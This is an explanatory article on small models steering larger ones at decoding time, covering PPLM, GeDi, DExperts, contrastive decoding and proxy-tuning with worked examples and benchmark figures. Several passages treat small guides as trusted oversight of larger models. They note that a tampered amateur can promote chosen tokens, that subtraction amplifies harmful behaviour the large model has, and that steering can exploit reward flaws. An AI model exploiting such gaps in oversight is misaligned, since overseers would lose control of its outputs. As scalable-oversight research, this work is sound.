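# Small guidance models steering larger models at decoding time

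## What it means for a small model to steer a larger one

Decoding-time guidance is a family of techniques in which a small language model influences the text of a much larger one as the larger model generates it, often at every word. The larger model's weights, or parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), stay fixed. The large model is called the *target model*, and the small model, or pair of small models, that steers it is called the *guide*.

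Researchers took up the idea mainly because small models take little compute to train. It also appeals to AI safety researchers because, if people can examine a small model thoroughly but a large one only superficially, they might be able to use the small one as a check on the large one. This would contribute to scalable oversight, the search for ways that weaker overseers can supervise more capable systems. Researchers don't yet know how much control remains as the capability gap between guide and target widens, and experiments so far have mostly used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

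### From logits to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. At every step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. (Some systems skip the lottery and always take the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.)

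Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text so far read "The customer's email was". The table shows the target's logits, the resulting probabilities, and how both change when a guide adds a small adjustment to two of the logits.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Adjustment | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 2 | 67% | −1 | 1 | 24% |
| polite | 1 | 24% | +1 | 2 | 67% |
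| long | 0 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 9% |

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three would change nothing, while adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds relative to any other by about 2.7. The change can also affect many later words, because every later step starts from a text that now contains "polite".

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's new probability multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The divergence for the change in the table is 0.42, and it would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

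### Base models and tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which has a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with 405 billion parameters, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with other politicians, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

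The tuning that makes this difference usually begins with worked examples of instructions and good responses, followed by preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, if this training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This failure is known as over-optimisation.

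Training usually limits how far a model moves from its starting point with a KL penalty. The penalty is subtracted from the reward and grows with the model's distance from that starting point, so a change is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. Lambert explains that the common version of the penalty is largest when a model puts substantial probability on text the original model treated as very unlikely.

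The visible effect of tuning a model is a change in its next-token probabilities. A guide is meant to produce a similar change from outside the larger model.

### Where a guide can act

Alternatives to steering include retraining the model, changing its input with a prompt, and checking its finished answer with a filter or reviewer. The last two leave the weights unchanged. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they work before, during or after decoding. Unlike a check afterwards, a method that acts during decoding can redirect a sentence before it goes wrong. But it takes more computation at each step, because the guide has to run alongside the target, and it often requires access to the target's internals.

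A guide acts most directly by changing the target's logits, as in the table. Alternatively, the target writes several continuations, the guide scores them, and the software keeps the best. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) distinguishes changing logits from this generate-and-rank approach, and both from tree search, which branches repeatedly as the text grows. In ranking, the guide can only pick from what the target has proposed, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats as a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods.

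A guide doesn't have to act at every token either. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened only where the target's probabilities were spread over many options. They found the best balance of effect and efficiency at an *intervention rate*, the share of tokens steered, between 20% and 80%.

Finally, steering can change the target's hidden activations, the intermediate values from which it computes the logits. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector to the last set of activations before the logits and adjust it to raise a reward, using models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the token probabilities, so the method penalises an estimate of the KL divergence rather than the vector's length. Without a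 penalty of some kind, the text degrades or the steering exploits flaws in the reward.

### PPLM, GeDi and DExperts

Modern methods descend from attempts, around 2020, to control the topic, sentiment and toxicity of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a version with 345 million parameters by changing its hidden activations. The guide was either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier with about a thousand trainable parameters for each attribute. At each token, the system calculated a small change to GPT-2's stored activations that would make the desired attribute more likely, applied it, and repeated this three to ten times. A KL-divergence penalty kept the altered predictions near the original ones, because the text otherwise soon became unrealistic.

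PPLM slowed GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.06 to 3.1 seconds per token, according to timings by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) in *GeDi*. Their own method took 0.095 seconds. It used a guide with 345 million parameters that made two predictions at each step, one as if the text belonged to the desired class (positive, say) and one as if it belonged to the opposite class. For every possible next token, the system used Bayes' rule to convert the two predictions into a probability that the resulting text was of the desired class. It then used these probabilities to reweight the target's own.

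Comparing the two predictions saves time and also largely cancels the guide's bias toward the subject it was trained on. A guide trained on film reviews, for example, will favour words like "cinematic" under either label, so the comparison mostly removes that preference and leaves the preference for positive words. The guide can then steer text on other subjects toward positivity. The guide and target must divide text into the same tokens.

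Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classification step and combined logits directly. They tuned one guide on comments that at least half of the human raters had marked as toxic, and another on comments that no rater had marked. With *z* for the target's logits, *z*⁺ for those of the guide trained on wanted text and *z*⁻ for those of the guide trained on unwanted text, the next token comes from

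softmax( *z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) )

where α sets the strength of the steering. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the target's probability for each token by the ratio of the two guides' probabilities, raised to the power α, and rescales. The system first discards tokens that the target itself considers too unlikely, so the guides cannot bring back a word from that tail.

GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Guides of the same size lowered this to 12.8%, and guides built on GPT-2 Small (124 million) lowered it to 11.8%, though the small guides reduced fluency more. Training on only about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor, was enough to match GeDi. These scores come from an automatic toxicity classifier. Human raters found a smaller difference, judging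 the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

Later work kept the formula but changed the guides. Proxy-tuning replaces the wanted and unwanted pair with two versions of a small model, one after general tuning and one before. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expression for both methods. The guides still have to be trained, which *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) treats as a drawback of the whole family of methods.

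### What the target's owner lets others see

How a small model can steer a larger one depends on the user's access to the larger model, the target. Someone who holds the target's weights can change its activations or its logits. Someone who can see the full set of logits, but not the weights, can still add a guide's adjustment to the logits. Many companies reveal only the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities after softmax) of the few most likely tokens, or only the finished text. Where log probabilities are available, they work as well as logits, because at any step the two differ by the same constant for every token. With only the finished text, the guide can still write prompts for the target or rank its candidate outputs.

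Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada, a closed model, when OpenAI's interface returned the top 100 log probabilities at each step. Few interfaces now return that many. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens. OpenAI's Responses interface returns at most 20, according to a list in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this access was more restricted on newer closed models, and that in several families, methods that rely on log probabilities could not be used with the newest release. This makes closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot tune, harder to steer from outside as well.

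### Cheaper to tune, safer to trust

Papers most often cite cost as the reason to tune a small guide instead of the large target. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that tuning a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters is often feasible where tuning one of 70 billion is not. Another reason is that outsiders cannot tune a model whose weights are closed. Private data could be a third. A hospital might train a guide on its own records without handing them to the company that owns the target, although the prompts, and anything the guide reveals in the text, could still reach that company.

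To measure whether cheap tuning works, researchers often report the *gap closed*: the improvement that guidance brings, divided by the improvement that direct tuning would bring. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with 7-billion-parameter guides. On GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems, the untuned target scored 9.6%, the guided target 32.0% and the directly tuned target 51.8%. The gap closed is

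(32.0 − 9.6) / (51.8 − 9.6) = 22.4 / 42.2 ≈ 53%.

The paper's average over five evaluations is 88% of the gap closed, even though nearly half the gap remains on one of them. The fraction also doesn't measure how much the target contributed. The tuned 7-billion-parameter guide alone scored 23.0% on GSM, which is about a third of the way from the untuned target's score to the tuned target's.

A *trusted model* is one whose behaviour its users have reason to rely on, for example because they know what data went into it, have tested it at length, or know it is too weak to do certain kinds of harm. To test whether such a model makes a larger one safer, an experiment would need a larger model that might misbehave, ideally in ways its testers had not anticipated, and a measure of whether the guide prevented the misbehaviour. Most papers in this field instead measure whether guidance makes an ordinary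 base model score more like a tuned one.

Success there does not settle the safety question, because the target model's own logits are still part of the sum. If "rude" had started with a logit of 5 in the earlier example, the same adjustment would have left it with a probability of 87%.

A guide's small size is not evidence that it is reliable. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a guide with 4 million parameters that accepts or rejects tokens proposed by target models with 3 to 8 billion. For most tokens, its decisions were close to random. Liu and colleagues cautioned in *DExperts* that even their "non-toxic" guide could not be truly free of social bias. It was trained on comments that no rater had objected to, but such comments can still be biased.

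## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weak model's predictions

DExperts steered GPT-2 away from toxic text partly by subtracting the predictions of a model tuned on toxic comments. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) showed that an ordinary small language model can fill that role without tuning. Small models share many of the faults of large ones, such as repeating themselves and drifting off topic, but show them more often. Subtracting the predictions of the small model (the *amateur*) from those of the large model that writes the text (the *expert*) should therefore leave mostly what the large model does better.

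### The score and the plausibility constraint

At each step both models give every token a probability. The score of a token is

log *p*(expert) − log *p*(amateur)

so a token does well if the expert rates it much more highly than the amateur does. Only some tokens may compete, however. Under the *plausibility constraint*, the expert's probability for a token must be at least α times its probability for its own top token. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1.

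Suppose the two models give three tokens these probabilities, with what is left spread over the rest of the vocabulary:

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Expert ÷ amateur | Score (natural log) | Passes at α = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.09 | yes |
| B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 3.7 | 1.31 | yes |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 3.00 | no |

Greedy decoding from the expert would choose A. C has the highest contrastive score of the three, but the expert assigns it a probability of only 0.02. That is below the cut-off of 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.06, which rules out C, so contrastive decoding chooses B.

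The constraint deals with two weaknesses of the raw score. First, the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In an example from Li and colleagues, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" got the highest score of all because its probability was 3 in a billion under the expert and 8 in a hundred trillion under the amateur. Second, a token that both models correctly give a high probability gets almost no score. After "unic", both gave "orn" a probability near 0.99, so it scored 0.0006, lower than bad continuations. But when the expert's top probability is that high, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so "orn" is the only candidate left.

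Without the constraint the method collapses. On Wikipedia prompts, with GPT-2 XL as the expert, removing it cut the MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01. (MAUVE is an automatic measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely a body of generated text resembles human writing.)

### Results on open-ended text

In the original experiments, the models wrote 256-token continuations of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. On this task, searching for the most probable continuation tends to produce repetitive text, while sampling tends to drift off topic. The main expert–amateur pairs were Meta's OPT-13B with OPT-125M (13 billion and 125 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small (1.5 billion and about 100 million). The experiments used beam search, keeping the five best partial texts at each step instead of just one.

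On Wikipedia prompts, OPT-13B scored 0.08 on MAUVE with greedy decoding, 0.89 with nucleus sampling (which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability) and 0.91 with contrastive decoding. The scores for GPT-2 XL were 0.05, 0.87 and 0.92. The gain over nucleus sampling was clearer in coherence, measured by how similar the continuation was in meaning to the prompt. OPT-13B scored 0.69 with contrastive decoding and 0.55 with nucleus sampling.

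Human raters judged contrastive decoding more coherent than nucleus sampling in 56% of Wikipedia comparisons with OPT-13B and less coherent in 24%, and the margin was wider with GPT-2 XL. Fluency was nearly tied with OPT-13B (42% to 38%), but raters leaned towards nucleus sampling on the fluency of GPT-2 XL's stories.

This kind of improvement may not require a second model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses one model and penalises tokens whose internal representations are too similar to those of earlier tokens. When both methods used GPT-2 XL, four native speakers preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of pairs, depending on the domain. Su helped invent contrastive search, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Contrastive decoding scored higher on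 MAUVE in all three domains even though the human raters preferred contrastive search, which is a reason to be wary of small MAUVE gains like those above.

### Choosing an amateur

Within the GPT-2 family, text improved as the gap in size between expert and amateur grew, and the best pair was the largest model with the smallest. Using the same model in both roles produced very repetitive text. But using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as the amateur gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73. Li and colleagues concluded that its mistakes were too crude to resemble the expert's. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which simple n-gram models made good amateurs, so the result may depend on how the n-gram model is built.

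The amateur's *temperature*, a number that divides its logits before softmax, also matters. A high temperature flattens the amateur's probabilities until the penalty is about equal for every token, and the repetition returns. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the tokens the amateur rates most likely. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

The amateur can be the same size as the expert if it is weaker at the task. *LightReasoner* (2025) used a mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters as the expert and a general model of the same size as the amateur, and reports an average gain of 12.1%, though it trained the expert on the contrast instead of applying it during decoding. The gain disappeared or became a loss when the amateur was better at mathematics than the expert. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the same model before and after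 tuning as amateur and expert, to produce training text that emphasises instruction-following. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a variant that needs no separate amateur. It relies on contrasting prompts and on techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network.

*Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) uses several amateur models instead of one. It either averages their log probabilities or penalises a token according to how many amateurs rank it highly. Gains levelled off at three amateurs. Raters found the result more coherent than ordinary contrastive decoding 57.6% of the time, with no gain in fluency. Decoding took 3.65 to 3.93 times as long as greedy decoding, compared with 2.14 times for one amateur. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline scores are hard to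 reconcile with the original ones. On news, the paper reports a diversity of 0.65 for ordinary contrastive decoding, while Li and colleagues reported 0.92 to 0.94.

### Reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned the method from a way of writing better prose into a way of solving more problems. They worked with logits and added a dial, β, for the strength of the penalty:

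(1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

At β = 0, the formula uses only the expert's predictions. As β grows, the choice of token approaches the choice under the original score. The formula is the same as in DExperts, with the large model serving as both the target and the guide trained on wanted text.

The experts were untuned models from Meta's first LLaMA family, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The prompts contained worked examples with the reasoning written out. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K arithmetic word problems each expert solved.

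| Strength of penalty (β) | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert alone) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

The largest expert gained up to 6.7 points, but lost 6.4 when the penalty was too strong. The choice of amateur mattered as much as the strength of the penalty. A fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered the 65B expert's score to 49.9, but a checkpoint from 10% of the way through such a model's training raised it to 57.0. Using the expert itself as the amateur, prompted with incorrect worked examples, gave a score of only 52.0.

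The gains did not extend to every task. At 65B, the score on MATH, a much harder set of problems, fell from 10.6 to 10.3. Results on commonsense questions were mixed, and scores on two tests of factual recall each fell by a little over two points. GSM8K scores did not improve consistently without written-out reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it can't help with problems far beyond both. In a sample of 100 GSM8K answers, contrastive decoding produced slightly fewer missing steps and misunderstandings but more arithmetic errors, though each difference was only a few answers.

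*Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) later tested the method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 7-billion-parameter amateur and reported uneven gains. The share of HumanEval programming problems solved rose from 28.7% to 37.2%. On GSM8K, the score rose only from 64.2% to 64.9%, with both models already tuned on the training problems.

### Why a larger gap can help

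Chang and colleagues explain the method as extrapolation. The formula above equals the expert's logit plus β times the difference between expert and amateur. If a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding extends that line past the expert to the logit of a larger model that nobody has trained. For a 65B expert, a 1.5B amateur and β = 0.5, this hypothetical model is √(65/1.5), or about 6.6, times the size of the expert, which is roughly 430 billion parameters. A smaller amateur makes the hypothetical model larger, and two widely spaced points usually give a better estimate of a trend than two close ones.

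Logits needn't change linearly as models grow, and the theory predicts that contrastive decoding can miss obvious answers when they don't. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, so the difference between them is small. Only the large model gives much weight to "Invertebrates", so the extrapolation ranks that answer first, although many invertebrates don't fit the clues. The plausibility constraint reduces this "obvious blindness" but doesn't remove it, since the expert may give the worse answer enough probability to pass. Chang and colleagues retrained the amateur so that the subtraction would follow a curve fitted to models of several sizes. With a 6.9-billion-parameter expert, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 65.8% for the expert alone, 67.1% with ordinary contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the retrained amateur.

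### What the second model costs

O'Brien and Lewis estimate that a 1.5B amateur adds 3.25% to the computation of a 65B expert. The added delay can be larger than 3.25%, particularly when the two models are closer in size. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that an 8B Llama 3.1 model took about 1.3 times as long to run with its 1B amateur as without it.

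Speculative decoding can offset the extra time that contrastive decoding takes. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Yuan and colleagues used the amateur as the drafter, so one small model both sped up the expert and corrected it. The 2026 paper instead uses a much lighter drafter trained to imitate the expert, and uses the amateur only for the check. This method ran 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding with 8B experts, and about twice as fast with 70B experts, without changing the distribution of the text.

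The same paper reports that at 81.1% of positions, the two models' probabilities for the token that contrastive decoding ranked first differed by a factor of less than 2.7. The amateur therefore has little effect at most positions, and the benefit probably comes from a minority of them.

### Does the subtraction do the work?

The sharpest criticism comes from work on models that describe images. There the amateur is usually the same model given a degraded input, such as a blurred picture, and the aim is to stop the model from mentioning objects that aren't in the image. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced the reported improvements to two side effects. First, the subtraction pushed answers towards "Yes". This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on one set of yes-or-no questions, where the model had been answering "No" too often, but lowered it from 80.9% to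 78.0% on another. Second, when answers were sampled, the plausibility constraint alone accounted for nearly all the gain. If a model gives "No" 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, a cut-off at a tenth of the top probability removes "Yes", so sampling always picks "No", just as greedy decoding would.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the subtracted difference with random noise of similar size. The resulting captions scored as well as or better than those made with the original difference.

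This applies only partly to text. O'Brien and Lewis compared their method with greedy decoding, where the constraint alone can't change the output because the expert's top token always passes. Their gain on GSM8K must therefore come from changing the logits. The constraint without the subtraction also gave no benefit when they sampled many answers and took a majority vote. Noise is harder to rule out as an explanation, because random changes to the logits might also break up the loops that make greedy text so poor. The same control would therefore be worth running on the original writing experiments.

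### A guide that need not be right

In most decoding-time guidance, the small model steers the target towards a desired quality, such as politeness, and the target's text gets worse if the small model's predictions are poor. The amateur in contrastive decoding is useful for its typical errors, so it can be far weaker than the expert, or even deliberately bad. When Sen and colleagues added an amateur tuned on toxic text to their set, the formality of the generated Wikipedia articles, as scored by a classifier, rose from 0.74 to 0.83.

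The subtraction corrects the amateur's errors only if the expert shares them. If the two models learned from different data, it reverses the amateur's biases. Chang and colleagues point out that an amateur that mentions Biden too often would make the expert mention Trump more. An amateur that someone has tampered with can also do harm. At α = 0.1, it can promote any token that the expert rates at least a tenth as probable as its top token, by giving that token a very low probability.

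The larger difficulty for oversight is that the subtraction strengthens whatever sets the expert apart from the amateur, good or bad. If the large model has a harmful behavior that the small one lacks, contrastive decoding will tend to amplify it. That could help researchers looking for rare failures, but a trusted guide is meant to suppress such behavior. Proxy-tuning's formula can be rearranged to show the same contrast between a large and a small base model, but it also adds the predictions of a small model tuned to behave as its developers want.

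## Proxy-tuning: how a small model's training is added to a large model

Tuning a small model changes the score it gives each possible next token. Proxy-tuning measures that change at every step and adds it to the scores of a larger model that has not had the tuning. Liu and colleagues introduced the name in 2024. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues had already derived the same formula, which they called *emulated fine-tuning*, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). They started from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to maximise a reward, and their derivation shows what the formula assumes and where it is only approximate.

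### The logit offset

At each step the target, the tuned guide and the untuned guide all process the text so far, and the software combines their logits:

softmax( target + α(tuned guide − untuned guide) )

The difference in brackets is the *logit offset*. The formula is the same as in DExperts, except for the choice of guides. Here is a single step with α = 1 and a three-token vocabulary.

| Token | Target logit | Tuned guide | Untuned guide | Offset | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
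|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 67% | 17% |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 24% | 77% |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9% | 6% |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for A by 1 and raised its logit for B by 1.5, so the target's logits move by the same amounts. C's logit does not change, but some of its probability shifts to B. With α = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C would be 40%, 51% and 9%, and with α = 2 they would be 2%, 96% and 2%.

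Liu and colleagues set α to 1 in their main experiments. They also tested values from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, using 7B guides. The share of truthful answers rose with α throughout this range. The share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because a stronger shift towards the tuned style also made the model decline to answer more often.

The same sum is also the tuned guide's logits plus the difference between the two untuned models' logits. In the table that difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which only makes C a little less likely. The tuned guide alone would have given probabilities of 16%, 74% and 10%, so the large model contributes very little here. It contributes more at steps where its predictions differ sharply from those of the small untuned model.

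The guides can come from a different model family than the target, as long as all three models share a vocabulary. The models can also receive different prompts. Liu and colleagues gave their tuned guide, a chat model, the special formatting used in its training and gave the two untuned models plain text.

### Tuning as an implicit reward

The derivation starts from training with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, suppose that developers want the model that maximises

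average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. Write *r*(*y*) for the reward of a complete response *y*, and define a candidate solution:

*p*\*(*y*) = *p*(base)(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the numerator over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to be maximised into

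β log *Z* − β × KL(new model ‖ *p*\*)

The first term is fixed. The second is a penalty that is zero only when the new model equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the best possible model. Ideal tuning therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Mitchell and colleagues run this backwards. Given a tuned model and its base, the reward must have been

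*r*(*y*) = β log( *p*(tuned)(*y*) / *p*(base)(*y*) ) + a constant

The log ratio is called the *implicit reward*, and it is high for responses that tuning made more likely. It can be treated as a reward even if the model wasn't trained with one, because any tuned model is optimal for some reward. But the ratio reflects whatever training changed, including any bad habits the model picked up, so a high implicit reward does not necessarily mean a good response.

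Once the reward is separate from the base model, it can be attached to a different one:

*p*(combined)(*y*) ∝ *p*(large base)(*y*) × *p*(small tuned)(*y*) / *p*(small base)(*y*)

Applying this token by token gives the logit-offset formula with α = 1. Changing α is equivalent to changing the penalty for moving away from the base model. For example, setting α to 2 has the same effect as halving β.

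Mitchell and colleagues show what each model contributes by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but hasn't learned the right one. The small base model spreads its probability over places and a year of birth. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the small base model's leaves a preference for places over years. The large base model has learned the right city but doesn't reliably answer the question. Multiplying its probabilities by that ratio makes the right city the most likely answer.

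In this derivation, the KL penalty now keeps the result close to the large base model. This is a drawback for anyone hoping to use a trusted guide, because the large model is the one in doubt. If the large model has a fault that the small one never had, tuning the small model may not have addressed that fault, so the offset may not correct it.

### A reward learned by a smaller model

When the base model is the untuned version of the guide, the formula reproduces the tuned guide exactly. With a larger base, the formula is meant to approximate the result of tuning that base directly, which introduces two sources of error.

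The reward itself may be limited, because a large model trained on the same examples might have learned distinctions that the small model cannot represent. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) proved that if the KL divergence between two base models is at most ε, and the reward doesn't favour any one option too extremely, then applying the reward to both gives models whose divergence is at most of order √ε. A guided target will therefore resemble the tuned guide when their base models are alike. The bound is of little use in the case that matters most, where the target is far more capable and its predictions differ a lot.

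Implicit rewards may also depend too much on wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares them with explicit reward models, which compute a score directly from a language model's internal representation of a response. The researchers trained both kinds on the same data, starting from the same six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were usually worse at ranking responses that had been paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The analysis suggests this is because raising the implicit reward of one response may leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another that means the same thing in different words. That could matter for proxy-tuning, since a large target model won't always phrase things as its guide would. However, the researchers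 used the rewards to rank finished responses, not to steer a model.

In another, more encouraging experiment, they trained a 1B model to tell whether a list of points traced a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a network once. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route than for an invalid one in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model couldn't generate any valid routes itself. So a small model's log ratio can be used to judge text that the model can't write, at least when training targets those judgements directly.

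In ordinary proxy-tuning, the guide is trained alone and is then used in a three-model sum. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT*, tried to reduce this mismatch by computing the sum during training too. They kept the target and the untuned guide fixed, so that the guide being trained learned whatever correction the target needed. The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks, with Llama 2 models.

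| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13B target, untuned | 54.9% |
| 7B guide, tuned, working alone | 70.6% |
| 13B target with ordinary proxy-tuning | 70.6% |
| 13B target with the guide trained inside the sum | 73.0% |
| 13B target, directly tuned | 76.5% |

Ordinary proxy-tuning did no better on average than the small guide alone. On one of the six tasks, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it scored 50.2%, below the untuned target's 53.9%. Training the guide inside the sum raised the score to 55.9%, but direct tuning reached 66.2%. Training inside the sum also requires the target's logits for every training example. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) builds on this approach and recommends giving the large model's contribution the same weight in training as in use. Too large a weight can make the guide depend on the large model and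 learn its mistakes.

### Normalising one token at a time

The second source of error would remain even if the small pair's reward were perfect. The combined formula defines probabilities for whole texts, and making them add up to one requires a sum over every possible text. That sum is too large to compute, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities over the vocabulary at each token.

The two are not equivalent, because the value of a token depends on what will follow it. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule. For each candidate token, the rule averages the exponentiated reward over all the ways the base model might continue after it, then adds the logarithm of that average to the token's logit.

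A tuned model's log ratio already contains such a forecast. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that at each token the ratio reflects the immediate reward plus the change in the reward expected from the rest of the text. This makes the token-by-token rule exact when the guide steers its own base model. But the forecast is for text the small model would write, and in proxy-tuning the large model strongly influences what comes next.

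A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a reply opens with "Thanks" or "Well" and then ends politely or rudely. The target chooses each opening half the time. It ends politely 90% of the time after "Thanks" and 10% of the time after "Well". The untuned guide ends politely 50% of the time after either opening, and the tuned guide 90% of the time. Since the opening doesn't affect how either guide ends the reply, suppose that tuning did not change the guide's choice of opening.

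| | Target alone | Guided token by token | Guided over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Thanks" | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Ends politely | 50% | 74% | 90% |

The target still opens with "Well" half the time when it is guided token by token, and after that opening the offset can raise the chance of a polite ending to only 50%. The exact version avoids the bad opening. A guide may therefore fail to prevent an early choice that is harmless in its own output but leads to bad output from the larger model.

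In a small experiment with GPT-2, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that multiplying predictions token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They combined the model's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" with its predictions after "My favorite author is", hoping to find people who were both. The token-by-token method put relatively too much probability on bland completions such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. The whole-completion method gave relatively more probability to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a single prompt that asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these, and the token-by-token scores only 0.090. The experiment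 used one old model and involved no subtraction, so it doesn't show how large the token-by-token error usually is in proxy-tuning.

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the token-level shortcut by generating many partial texts in parallel and weighting each one. It periodically copies the promising texts and drops the rest. With enough partial texts, the result approaches the whole-text distribution, but each one adds computation. Search methods can also look ahead by scoring several candidate continuations with the same log ratio.

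### Separating pretraining from tuning

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to measure separately what a model gains from pretraining at a larger scale and from tuning at a larger scale, because the two scales usually increase together. Their formula can combine a large base with a small pair's tuning, which they call *up-scaling*, or a small base with a large pair's tuning, which they call *down-scaling*. Up-scaling is the same as proxy-tuning.

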